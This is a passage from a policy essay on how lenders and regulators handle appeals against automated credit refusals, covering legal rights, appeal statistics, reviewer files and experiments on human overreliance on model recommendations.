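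The number of reversals doesn't show whether reviewers are catching wrong refusals. Suppose reviewers at two lenders each reverse 1% of the refusals they see, but 1% of those refusals are wrong at the first lender and 20% at the second. The first lender's reviewers could be catching every mistake, while the second's are missing nearly all of them. A regulator would need to know how often the refusals were wrong, which lenders mostly don't know themselves.

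Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Other articles require lenders to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and require the maker to supply information about the system's accuracy, including, where appropriate, its accuracy for particular groups of people.

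Information about accuracy may be the most useful of these. A reviewer who learns that the model can't separate good from bad risks among people with short credit histories has a reason to check those files more carefully. Making reviewers aware of overreliance is less promising. In the experiments on explanations, people who could disagree with a model still accepted many of its mistakes, and nothing suggests that a reminder in training would have made much difference.

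British law sets no fixed standard for meaningful human involvement in a decision. Anyone assessing it must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and a minister can make regulations that define it for particular cases.

Rijo reports that California's new rules on automated decisions will bind businesses from 1 January 2027. Under these rules, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is unusually good because it requires knowledge as well as authority. Unfortunately, California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the rules will miss a large share of loan applications. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, gave people a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where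 technically feasible.

### Whether the applicant can add evidence

The Consumer Credit Directive may bar the lender from considering the woman's best evidence, her hospital papers. Article 18(8) lets her express her point of view, but Article 18(3) excludes the GDPR's special categories of data, including health data, from what a lender may use to assess creditworthiness. It makes no exception for papers the applicant sends in herself. A cautious lender could conclude that its reviewer may listen to her but must not take her illness into account.

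A court might read the directive more generously, since the right to express a view would otherwise do little for anyone who fell behind because of illness. Until one does, she would be safer proving just the financial side. Payslips could show that her income dropped for three months and then recovered, and her employer could confirm that she is back at work, without any mention of a hospital. That evidence is weaker, because the reviewer can't learn from it why her income dropped or whether it is likely to drop again.

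The GDPR gives her other options. Under the 2017 guidelines, a reviewer should consider any additional information the person provides. Article 16 also lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary with a supplementary statement. However, completing the record doesn't oblige a lender to change its decision, and the lender needs a legal basis, such as her explicit consent, to process health data.

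American rules cover her situation almost exactly. Lenders generally may not use medical information to decide who gets credit, but Regulation V, another federal rule, allows it if the applicant specifically asks the lender to consider it because of their particular circumstances and the lender documents the request. If an applicant asks, Regulation B also requires a lender that uses credit history to consider any information suggesting that the history misrepresents their creditworthiness, which includes her hospital papers.

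However, she has to know to ask, preferably before the decision. After a refusal, Regulation B gives her no right to have the same application reopened, so she may have to apply again and attach the papers. If the problem is an error in her credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, she can add a short statement to her file, but a model that uses only coded data won't take it into account.

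So the European applicant has a clearer right to a reviewer, while the American has a clearer right to have this evidence considered. Neither set of rights requires a person to look at the papers after the model has refused her, which is what she needs.

### Accurate reasons for a mistaken refusal

When Congress extended the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee hoped the duty would discourage discrimination and teach people how to improve their credit. The committee also expected it to give applicants a chance to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information. The reasons only partly achieve that last aim.

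Rejection notices are most useful when the inputs were incorrect. A notice that cites a bankruptcy will alert someone who has never been bankrupt. A notice that names a factor, such as "length of employment", without giving its value is less useful. In Europe, though, the applicant can also demand a copy of the data, and someone who compares it with the notice may find the error without understanding the model.

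A lender's reasons for a refusal can't include a relevant fact that the lender never had. If a lender refused everyone with the same inputs as the woman, they would all get the same accurate notice, including those whose hospital stays gave them good grounds for a reversal. At best, the notice can prompt those people to tell the lender about their hospital stays.

None of these laws requires a lender to tell an applicant that an equally good model from the same process would have approved them. The laws also don't require the lender to say how often the chosen model has been wrong about people with similar records. The directive's reference to the "logic and risks" of automated processing might cover error rates, but a lender could plausibly read it as requiring only general warnings. Yet the legal cases Stewart collected weakly suggest that evidence of how a system treats people matters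 in disputes.

Stricter rules on reasons would still help some people, especially those with errors in their files. They would do little for an applicant like the woman, who already knows that her missed payments counted against her and can't undo them.

### Whether human review protects people or the model

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies with such requirements. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. All of them assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from experiments and field studies that people mostly can't.

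If he is right, reviewers miss mistakes, and requiring human review also makes bad systems look acceptable and shifts responsibility away from those who bought or built them. A government can adopt a flawed algorithm and answer its critics by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, it can blame the official who failed to intervene, although nobody could reasonably have expected that official to succeed.

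Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision before it starts using one, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The evidence on oversight like that in the fraud experiments would be discouraging, so an agency proposing it would have to redesign the process or give up the algorithm.

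His proposal is for governments, and a private lender doesn't need a public vote to change its credit model. But a bank supervisor could ask for the same evidence. It could require the lender to show, on past loans or in a trial, that employees' overrides improve decisions, not just that their job description lets them override. The Chinese and American lenders discussed earlier have data for at least part of such a test.

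Green's criticism applies most strongly to routine checks of a model's recommendations, made before anyone has complained. Appeals differ because applicants choose which decisions to contest and may supply facts the model lacked. A reviewer who is moderately good at spotting errors can lower accuracy when reviewing every decision but raise it when reviewing only appeals, if enough of the appealed decisions are wrong. Evidence that people oversee models badly therefore doesn't show that they judge appeals badly, especially when the applicant has sent a document that settles a factual question.

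Approving a model in advance can't replace an appeal either. A model might pass any reasonable public test, with accurate estimates for every group, and still refuse the woman because it has no input for hospital stays. Whoever approved it would have known that it would misjudge some people, but not that she would be one of them, so she still needs someone to consider her case.

But review rights help only the people who use them. PPC Land reports a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people, ten of them appeal, and its reviewers reverse six of those refusals. The right helps six people a lot and leaves the other 94 no worse off. Green's objection applies if the lender, or its supervisor, then cites the appeals procedure as a reason not to look for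 the 94.

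## What do successful appeals reveal about a model's errors?

Successful appeals mostly reveal facts that a lender didn't have when it rejected someone. They are a poor guide to how often the lender's model is wrong, because few rejected people appeal and those who do may have unusually good or bad cases.

Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal, and its reviewers reverse 60 of those rejections. It is tempting to conclude that about 60% of the lender's rejections are wrong, in the sense that someone with all the obtainable facts would reverse them. But even if the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, they looked at only 100 cases. If the other 900 rejections were all right, the lender was wrong 6% of the time, and if they were all wrong, it was wrong 96% of the time. With $R$ rejections, $A$ appeals and $V$ reversals, the share of rejections that were wrong, $e$,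 can be anywhere in the range

$$\frac{V}{R} \le e \le \frac{V + (R - A)}{R}$$

The width of this range is the share of people who didn't appeal, here 90%. A higher success rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it.

### Small businesses and British banks

In 2011 the largest British banks agreed to let businesses with a turnover below £25 million appeal when a bank refused them credit. Someone else at the same bank, usually a more senior lender, hears the appeal. An outside reviewer, Russel Griggs, monitored the process and published annual reports.

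According to RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013), the banks refused 102,900 applications in the year to March 2013. Businesses appealed against 3,311 of these refusals, and the banks reversed 1,297, or 39%. By the formula above, between 1% and 98% of the refusals could have been wrong.

People drew opposite conclusions from figures like these. After the first year, in which the banks also reversed about 40% of appeals, Prosser (2012), in *Don't give too much credit to bank claims on small-firm loans*, inferred that banks were wrongly refusing a very large number of businesses. City A.M.'s *Banks deemed open to lending* instead stressed that only 2% of rejected firms had appealed. The first reading assumes that firms that didn't appeal had cases as good as those that did, and the second assumes that they had no case. In a debate reproduced by Parallel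 Parliament (2014), the MP Andrew Stunell read out a letter in which a Treasury minister wrote that a 40% reversal rate "shows that the process works". Stunell replied that in any other system, such a rate would suggest that something was wrong with the first decisions.

The rate fell to 31.7% in the third year and 20.8% in the first nine months of the fourth. City A.M.'s *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned* took this as a sign of better decisions. That may be right, but the number of appeals was also rising, and the additional appeals may have been weaker. If another 100 people appealed in the example above and 20 of them succeeded, the reversal rate would fall from 60% to 40% without any change in the lender's rejections. The trade magazine MPA reports that the British rate was back up to 28.7% in the year to March 2017, by which time businesses had made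 almost 19,500 appeals and won 31.4% of them.

### Why banks changed their minds

A reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first decision was wrong. *Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013) counts a decision as reversed if the bank and the business reach a lending agreement that satisfies both, even if the business doesn't get what it first asked for. RBS adds that in most successful appeals the final arrangement looked very different from the original request. If a bank refuses a business £50,000 and later agrees to lend it £20,000, the first decision may have been right.

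In *Loosening the purse strings* (Nicholson, 2014), Griggs says that in over 90% of successful appeals the business had supplied better information. Some of it corrected the business's own mistakes. *SME remedies* (Griggs, 2016) describes small firms that got their figures wrong because they misunderstood terms such as revenue and net profit, or mixed up personal and business costs. A model can't correct a wrong profit figure that the applicant entered.

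Automated scoring played a large part in refusals of smaller loans. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), Griggs said that banks might credit-score anyone borrowing less than £25,000. Most banks bought data and ran their own algorithm, but some bought a finished score. He described a business owner whose score fell because she had moved in with her boyfriend and dropped off the voters' register. Her bank refused her a loan, and its manager took a while to find out why. Once she had registered again, the bank lent her the money. Her ability to repay presumably hadn't changed, so the score had relied on a misleading clue in her case.

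The published totals combine refusals based on scores with refusals by lending staff, so they don't show how often a model was at fault. They would also miss an important kind of model error, in which the model misjudges risk from correct records. In an earlier example, a model gave people with short credit histories a 14% risk of default, although only 8% of them would default. Lloyds Bank tells customers that it is unlikely to change a credit-scoring decision without new information. These people may have none to add, so they would probably lose their appeals, and the lender would count their refusals as correct decisions.

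Reviewers may also reject good appeals, since they work for the bank that made the first decision. Griggs's team checked a share of the appeal decisions and told Nicholson it hadn't found one it disagreed with. That is reassuring about how banks handled the evidence they had, but less so about evidence they never asked for. The Treasury said in Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services* (2016) that it hadn't assessed the effect of having the same bank hear the appeal. In Ireland, a separate Credit Review Service looks at refusals and has supported almost 60% of the businesses and farms that appealed, according to the Department of Finance's *Tánaiste publishes SME credit demand survey for 2025*. The higher rate could mean that an outside reviewer is more willing to disagree with a bank, or that only firms with strong cases go there.

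Whether borrowers repay loans granted on appeal is better evidence about the original refusals than the reversals themselves. Griggs told the Treasury Committee that several banks had tracked these loans, and that in most cases they defaulted at the same rate as other loans, though some banks disagreed. This suggests that the second decisions were reasonable. It doesn't show that some banks were bad at choosing borrowers, as one MP concluded, because the banks had examined these borrowers twice, usually with better information, and had often changed the terms.

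### Refused treatment in the United States

American health insurance has far more appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. They require advance approval for some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, wholly or in part. The table compares these refusals with the British ones.

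| | Example | British banks, year to March 2013 | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 102,900 | 4.1 million |
| Share that led to an appeal | 10% | 3.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 60% | 39% | 80.7% |
| Share of refusals that could have been wrong | 6% to 96% | 1% to 98% | 9% to 98% |

These figures don't show whether a model or a person made the first decision. KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but the data it analyses cover only the numbers of decisions and appeals and their outcomes. The 80.7% is therefore not the error rate of an AI system, or even of insurers in general. KFF also notes that some original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment.

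Many more refusals might be reversed if people appealed them. The share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded in every year. If patients with strong cases had already been appealing and the additional appeals were weak, the success rate should have fallen, as it did in Britain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of treatments and insurers may have changed too, and it can't establish how many of the 88.5% of refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 would have been reversed.

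Appeal rates and success rates vary widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS Health. Appeals succeeded 51.0% of the time at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene. Appeals against an insurer might succeed often because it refuses carelessly, asks for too few documents at first, or has generous reviewers.

### Why people don't appeal

A survey in early 2014 found that only 12% of small businesses in Britain were aware they could appeal when a bank refused them a loan. Most of the firms surveyed weren't looking for a loan, so awareness among rejected firms may have been higher. But Stunell complained that some banks still didn't mention appeals in their refusal letters.

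Others had practical reasons not to appeal. A company in Stunell's constituency that needed a short-term loan didn't appeal because the answer would have come too late. The government also told MPs that 37% of businesses gave up looking for finance after their first rejection. Businesses that do want to appeal have little time to collect evidence, since Lloyds Bank's *Lending appeals* sets a limit of 30 days from the date of the refusal letter.

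People may also not know what to challenge in an appeal. The business owner who had dropped off the voters' register could fix the problem only once someone had found it. Applicants who don't realise that a score decided the case have little reason to look for a problem like that, and may assume that a banker disliked the business plan. Griggs said that some managers could tell customers only that they had failed the credit score. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against British lenders, told one man that it couldn't make Lloyds give the specific reason for refusing him a personal loan. A credit reference agency had told him that his rating was excellent, so he had no obvious mistake to correct.

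These obstacles probably affect some people more than others. Griggs found that the smallest firms tended to know least about finance. This makes them more likely to submit wrong figures, and they may also find it harder to notice the mistake and argue their case. If so, the people who are wrongly refused most often are also the least likely to report it.

### Using reversals to correct a model

A lender can learn from a reversal by recording what caused it. If an input was wrong, the lender can look for the same mistake in other files. If a relevant fact was missing, it can ask for that fact on the application form. After working with Griggs, two British banks similarly began to gather more information before deciding, and their refusals fell substantially. Banks also began having someone look again at an application before refusing it.

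These were changes to how banks handled applications. Changing the model itself takes more evidence. The woman with the hospital papers might win her appeal, but one case can't show how illness affects repayment. If reviewers recorded the dates of illness consistently, and the lender followed the resulting loans for long enough, it could eventually estimate the effect and add an input for it to the model. The lender should base this work on repayment records, because a model trained to predict reversals would only learn what reviewers tend to accept, including their mistakes.

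Learning from appeals alone also favours people who complain. Suppose a lender rejects 500 people who applied at a branch and 500 who applied online, and 50 rejections in each group are wrong. Half of the wrongly rejected branch applicants appeal, perhaps because an advisor suggests it, but only a tenth of the wrongly rejected online applicants do. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 25 branch rejections and five online ones. A lender that treats all other rejections as correct will conclude that 5% of its branch rejections and 1% of its online rejections were wrong, when the true figure is 10% for both. If it adjusts the model to fit those results, the model will become more lenient towards branch applicants but still wrongly reject most of the same online applicants.

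Giving extra weight to the few online appeals would help only if the people who appealed were like those who didn't. But people who appeal may be more likely to have evidence against the decision. For example, if two people missed the same payments, the one with hospital papers has more reason to appeal.

### Checking rejections that nobody appealed

A lender can avoid much of this problem by reviewing a random sample of the rejections that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of the 900 in the first example, chosen at random, and find that five were wrong. That suggests about 45 wrong rejections among the 900. Adding the 60 reversed on appeal gives about 105, or 10.5% of all rejections. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 16%. Using the appeals alone, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%.

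Griggs tried a version of this at the British banks. His team looked at refusals that nobody had appealed and concluded that 2% to 5% of the businesses could have had a case for reconsideration. If the same share applied in the year to March 2013, roughly 2,000 to 5,000 businesses could have had a case, compared with the 1,297 that won their appeals. Even if every business in both groups had deserved a loan, only about 3% to 6% of refusals would have been wrong, far below what Prosser feared.

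The minister in the debate thought the 2% to 5% was too small to be a significant problem. Stunell answered with figures from one bank, which had refused about 53,000 applications and received 1,063 appeals, of which 117 succeeded. Appeals against another 2% of the refusals would have doubled the total number of appeals. Both had a point, since a low error rate can still leave most of the wrongly refused businesses without a remedy.

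The estimate could be too high, because some businesses with a case for reconsideration might still have been refused. It could also be too low if the team relied on what was already in the files, because new information decided more than 90% of successful appeals. A check of the woman's file, for instance, would find the missed payments and no reason to doubt the refusal.

Reviewers would therefore have to contact the people in the sample and ask for the evidence they would want in an appeal. Some people won't reply, perhaps for the same reasons they didn't appeal. If 40 of the 100 don't answer and five of the other 60 were wrongly rejected, the share of wrong rejections in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 45%. A lender would learn more from a smaller sample if it reached nearly everyone in it. Even then, it wouldn't find people whose records are complete but whose risk the model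 overstates, unless it also lent to some rejected applicants and saw whether they repaid.

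## What should a reviewer be given to judge an appeal?

To judge an appeal, a reviewer needs the recorded inputs and their sources, a list of facts the model doesn't use, and the applicant's new evidence. The reviewer also needs to know how accurate the model has been for similar people, how far its estimate was from the cut-off, and what the new estimate is if any inputs have been corrected.

| Item in the file | What the reviewer uses it to judge |
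|---|---|
| Inputs and where each came from | Whether the record is correct |
| Facts the model ignores | Whether the applicant's evidence is new or the model has already used it |
| Past defaults among similar borrowers | Whether to trust the estimate for people with this record |
| Estimate and cut-off | How strong the new evidence must be |
| Estimate from the corrected record | Whether the correction is enough to reverse the decision |
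| The applicant's new evidence | Whether this person is a better risk than others with the same record |

Sources matter because a start date someone typed in is more likely to be wrong than a balance from the bank's own accounts. The lender can write the list of ignored facts once for each model. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, offers a starting point for this list in *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), developed with a group of banks. Traditional credit scores typically leave out rent, utility bills and newer products such as buy-now-pay-later loans, and their predictions can quickly become unreliable when someone loses a job.

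### One appeal from start to finish

The woman with the hospital papers appeals. The lender's records still say she has been in her job for four months instead of four years. Her review file might look like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | Three in a row, March to May last year (credit agency) |
| Time in job | Four months (typed in from the application form) |
| Income | $3,200 a month (payslips) |
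| Facts the model ignores | Illness, any other reason for a late payment, rent |
| New evidence | Hospital letter covering late February to mid-May; payslips with reduced pay until June and full pay since; employer's letter confirming four years in the job |
| Original estimate and cut-off | 14% and 10% |
| Estimate with the correct start date | 12% |
| Track record | 256 defaults among 2,000 similar borrowers, against 250 predicted |
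| Strength needed | 1.23 |

The track record comes from years when the lender had a higher cut-off and still lent to such people. A lender that had always refused them would have no such figures, and should say so in the file. The last row follows from the override rule. If $p$ is the corrected estimate and $\tau$ the cut-off, the new evidence must be more common among people who repay than among people who default by a factor of at least

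$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{\tau/(1-\tau)} = \frac{0.12/0.88}{0.10/0.90} \approx 1.23$$

The lender shows the last four rows only after the reviewer has written down how strong the new evidence is. Otherwise a reviewer who wants to help her, or to be rid of the case, could choose whatever number gives the desired answer. The review then goes as follows:

1. The reviewer checks the record. The employer's letter and old payslips confirm the four years, so the reviewer corrects the start date and has the model run again.
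2. The reviewer tests her explanation. She missed no payments before she went into hospital or after her full pay resumed, so the dates fit. The reviewer also looks for evidence against her, and phones to ask whether she expects more treatment and whether she still owes money for the last one.
3. The reviewer judges the strength of the evidence by imagining 100 people with her corrected record who would repay and 100 who would default. How many in each group could show an illness that had ended and an income that had recovered? The reviewer guesses six in the first group and three or four in the second, and writes down a factor of 1.5 to 2.
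4. The reviewer opens the rest of the file. The correction alone isn't enough, because 12% is still above the cut-off. Similar borrowers defaulted about as often as the model predicted, so there is no general reason to distrust the 12%. But the evidence is stronger than the 1.23 required.
5. The reviewer approves the loan. A factor of 1.5 gives a risk of 8.3%, and a factor of 2 gives 6.4%.

The reviewer must not count anything twice. Her four years in the job are already included in the 12%, so the employer's letter can't also count as a sign of stability. Her punctual payments since June are already in the credit record. The new information is that she was ill and has recovered.

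The lender's reply could be short:

> We had recorded the wrong start date for your job. Correcting it lowered our estimate of the risk, but not by enough to approve the loan on that basis alone. Your documents show that you missed payments only while you were ill and that your income has recovered, so we have approved the loan.

The same file could lead to a refusal if she had missed a payment in January, before she fell ill. The reviewer might then put the factor at 1.1, which leaves the risk at 11%. European consumer credit rules may also stop a lender from using the hospital letter. The payslips alone might then give a factor of 1.3, which would bring the risk to 9.5%, only just low enough.

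### With only a score and four reasons

Many reviewers might instead get the score and the four inputs that raised it most. For this woman, the page would show a score of 14%, missed payments, a short time in her job and two minor factors. The reviewer could believe every word of her letter and still be unable to tell whether it is enough to overturn the decision.

The wrong start date is especially easy to miss because "short time in job" looks like a fact about her rather than an entry that someone typed. Missing the typing error could reverse the decision, even if the reviewer judges her illness in the same way. Suppose the reviewer judges the new evidence to be worth a factor of 1.3. Starting from 14%, that gives a risk of 11.1%, and the reviewer refuses the loan. Starting from the corrected 12%, it gives 9.5%, and the reviewer approves it.

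Giving the reviewer four reasons also steers them toward asking whether missed payments are a sensible thing to count. They are sensible to count, but the reviewer needs to ask whether this applicant's missed payments mean what missed payments usually mean.

### What the applicant needs

The woman needs less than the reviewer, because she only has to supply facts and say why they matter. She needs the values recorded for her inputs, including the four months. She also needs to know which inputs counted most against her, which relevant facts the model doesn't use, and where to send evidence. The list of unused facts may be the most useful, since it would prompt her to mention her illness.

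The applicant can argue her case without knowing the model's track record or formula. But it would help her to know roughly how far she was from the cut-off, because someone with an estimated risk of 40% needs far stronger evidence and might prefer not to spend a week collecting letters. If she claims that the model is unreliable for people like her, the reviewer has to check, since only the lender has the data. She then has to trust the lender's figures, so a supervisor has good reason to inspect them.

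### Evidence for and against each option

Most decision aids recommend an answer and explain it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that they instead show evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is considering, then points out the evidence for and against it.

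Miller argues that people fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it. He says good decision makers use intuition to find a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each. He intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore, so it suits appeals better than routine screening of applications.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a tool of this kind. For each fact it calculates a weight of evidence,

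$$\log \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{option})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{other options})}$$

which is positive if the fact supports the option and negative if it counts against it. The ratio inside the logarithm is the kind that the reviewer estimated for the hospital papers. Adding up the weights gives a total for each option, but only if the facts are unrelated once the option is fixed. Credit files often break that condition, since people who miss card payments tend to miss car payments too.

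They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high.

| What people saw | Wrong predictions followed | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, without the prediction | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction seems to have produced nearly all the drop in overreliance. Showing evidence about every option then led people to reject fewer correct predictions, without increasing the time they took to decide.

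However, the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people disagree with the model. If the same changes occurred in a lender's yes-or-no decisions, reviewers would catch about 21 more of every 100 wrong refusals but also reverse about seven more of every 100 correct ones. Accuracy would improve only if more than about 24% of the refusals were wrong. That could be true of appealed refusals, but is less likely for refusals in general.

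The tool also couldn't protect people from misleading evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up group who saw it chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. Their average squared error was 0.173 with only the model's estimate, 0.185 with evidence on both sides, and 0.200 without help. It was 0.230 when people had to click to see the evidence, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Each person made only four estimates, and the differences could be due to chance. Still, only 63% of those who had to click opened the evidence every time, so a lender shouldn't hide important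 parts of a review file behind buttons.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked alone. People who saw evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those who worked alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. People who knew more about the subject were better at the task, but their standards shifted just as much.

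A stable standard isn't necessarily a good one. People without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower standard could have been an improvement. A loan reviewer doesn't have to decide by instinct how much evidence is enough, because the cut-off determines that. The experiment does support asking reviewers to judge the new evidence before they see the model's estimate. They will already know that the lender refused the loan, but they needn't know how far the application fell short of the cut-off.

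### Authority, time and training

Besides a complete file, a reviewer needs the time, training, guidance and authority to act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisors could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

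Reviewers need authority to reverse the refusal without asking the person who made it. Wide discretion doesn't guarantee better decisions, as Züger and colleagues point out in their study of German lending, so the lender should also say what counts as a good reason.

Reviewers also need time, mainly to gather information. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice from an AI, but also rejected more of its correct advice. They may have taken longer because they already had doubts. Either way, spending ten minutes phoning an employer will probably help more than rereading the same page.

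The EDPS recommends training staff with cases in which the system failed, and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced overreliance. A lender could use old appeals that were decided by a wrong input or a missing fact. It should also include refusals that were correct even though the applicant wrote a moving letter, or reviewers may only learn to doubt the system more.

Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the model without being punished. Züger and colleagues found that bank staff may be less willing to depart from a recommendation if they fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision. A reviewer who correctly grants 100 appeals, each with an 8% risk of default, should expect about eight defaults. If managers treat each default as a mistake, the reviewer's safest course is to refuse every appeal, because the lender rarely finds out about wrong refusals.

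Employers also influence reviewers in subtler ways. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. Telling reviewers to be fair is therefore unlikely to achieve much if the lender rewards something else.

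### What to record about each override

A researcher told Züger and colleagues about a bank that will turn down a loan if an employee has a bad feeling about it, even when everything looks good. Nobody can check such a decision or learn from it. The EDPS suggests asking staff to explain why they reject an output and, when there is time, to record their own decision before they see the system's. A lender could record the following for every appeal, including those it refuses:

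- the inputs, estimate, cut-off and version of the model at the time
- the ground for the decision, such as a wrong input, a new fact or a company policy
- the evidence, and how the reviewer checked it
- the reviewer's judgement of its strength, written before seeing the estimate
- the resulting risk, the decision, the reviewer's name and the time spent
- whether the borrower later repaid, if there was a loan

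The lender can then use the records to tell which reviewers help, provided it assigns appeals at random. Suppose three reviewers each get 400 appeals from people whose estimated risk of default averages 14%. As before, the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default.

| Reviewer | Loans approved | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 7 | $15,000 |
| Ben | 100 | 13 | −$15,000 |
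| Carla | 20 | 0 | $10,000 |

Ben's borrowers defaulted almost as often as the model predicted, so he may be choosing almost at random. Carla had no defaults, so a manager who looked only at default rates would have rated her above Anna, even though Anna earned more. If Anna would have approved everyone Carla did, Anna's other 80 loans had seven defaults, a rate of just under 9%, so Carla turned away people the lender should have accepted.

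These numbers are too small to act on. The gap between Anna and Ben could easily be luck, and the lender would need about 400 approved loans from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Few lenders will have that many appeals. They can learn sooner by pooling the loans approved by all reviewers and comparing results by the grounds for approval. If loans approved after a documented correction do well and those approved on a general impression do badly, the lender can restrict approvals based on general impressions without judging any individual reviewer.

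Test cases give faster results. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that American bank leaders have begun to worry that bored employees miss the errors of models that are usually right. Airports add images of fictional weapons to X-ray screens to keep staff alert, and the EDPS suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. A lender could add an old file with a known data error to reviewers' work and see who finds it. This would test whether reviewers check the record, but not how well they judge an illness.

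The EDPS also recommends auditing how often staff agree with the system. In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That could mean the police rarely questioned it, or that it was usually right. Having two reviewers judge the same appeal separately provides better evidence, because the lender can examine the files they disagree on.

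### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Lenders may object that people will game any model they understand. The danger is greater when an input is easy to change without changing the risk. The woman can't undo her missed payments by learning that they counted, but anyone can change the amount they ask for. People can also game new evidence. Suppose 20% of applicants who will repay send a certain kind of letter, compared with 10% of those who will default. Receiving the letter then halves the estimated odds of default. If word spreads and 20% of both groups send it, the letter no longer helps predict default. Lenders should verify documents with whoever issued them and check their records to see whether each type of evidence still predicts repayment.

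Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because most of the file stays with the lender. The applicant gets only her own data and the reasons for her refusal, which wouldn't let a competitor copy the model. The problem is harder when the lender buys its score from an agency and can't see how the score is calculated. Even then, the agency could calculate a new score from the corrected record without revealing its formula.

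Cost is a more serious objection. A computer can assemble most of the file, so the main expense is the reviewer's time. If a review costs $30 and a justified reversal earns the lender about $120, reviews cover their cost when at least one appeal in four deserves to succeed. If fewer do, lenders will be tempted to skimp on reviews.

Small lenders may also lack the data for a track record. Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that smaller banks could find it hard to govern their models as Hong Kong's regulator proposes. They could start with the parts of the file that are easiest to provide, such as the recorded inputs, their sources and a way to rerun the model.

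### Loans prepared by AI agents

An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal with little supervision. For a loan application, it might collect bank statements, sort the payments into categories, apply the lender's rules, run a credit model and write the refusal. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the agent will make at least one mistake on about one application in ten. A reviewer who sees only the final score can't tell which step to check.

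Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by the master's student Kerry Thornhill to a discussion paper from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes an imaginary loan application. Mei Lau earns a salary of 24,000 Hong Kong dollars a month and another 6,000 from a regular contract. The loan requires a monthly income of 30,000. The AI agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts, leaves them out of her income and refuses the loan.

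The refusal notice names the category the agent excluded, so Mei can explain what the payments are. The reviewer compares her bank statements and contract with the saved record of the agent's decision, and corrects the category. Nobody needs to know how the agent works internally. The reviewer withdraws the reason for the refusal, but the bank still has to decide whether to lend, because the later steps used the wrong income.

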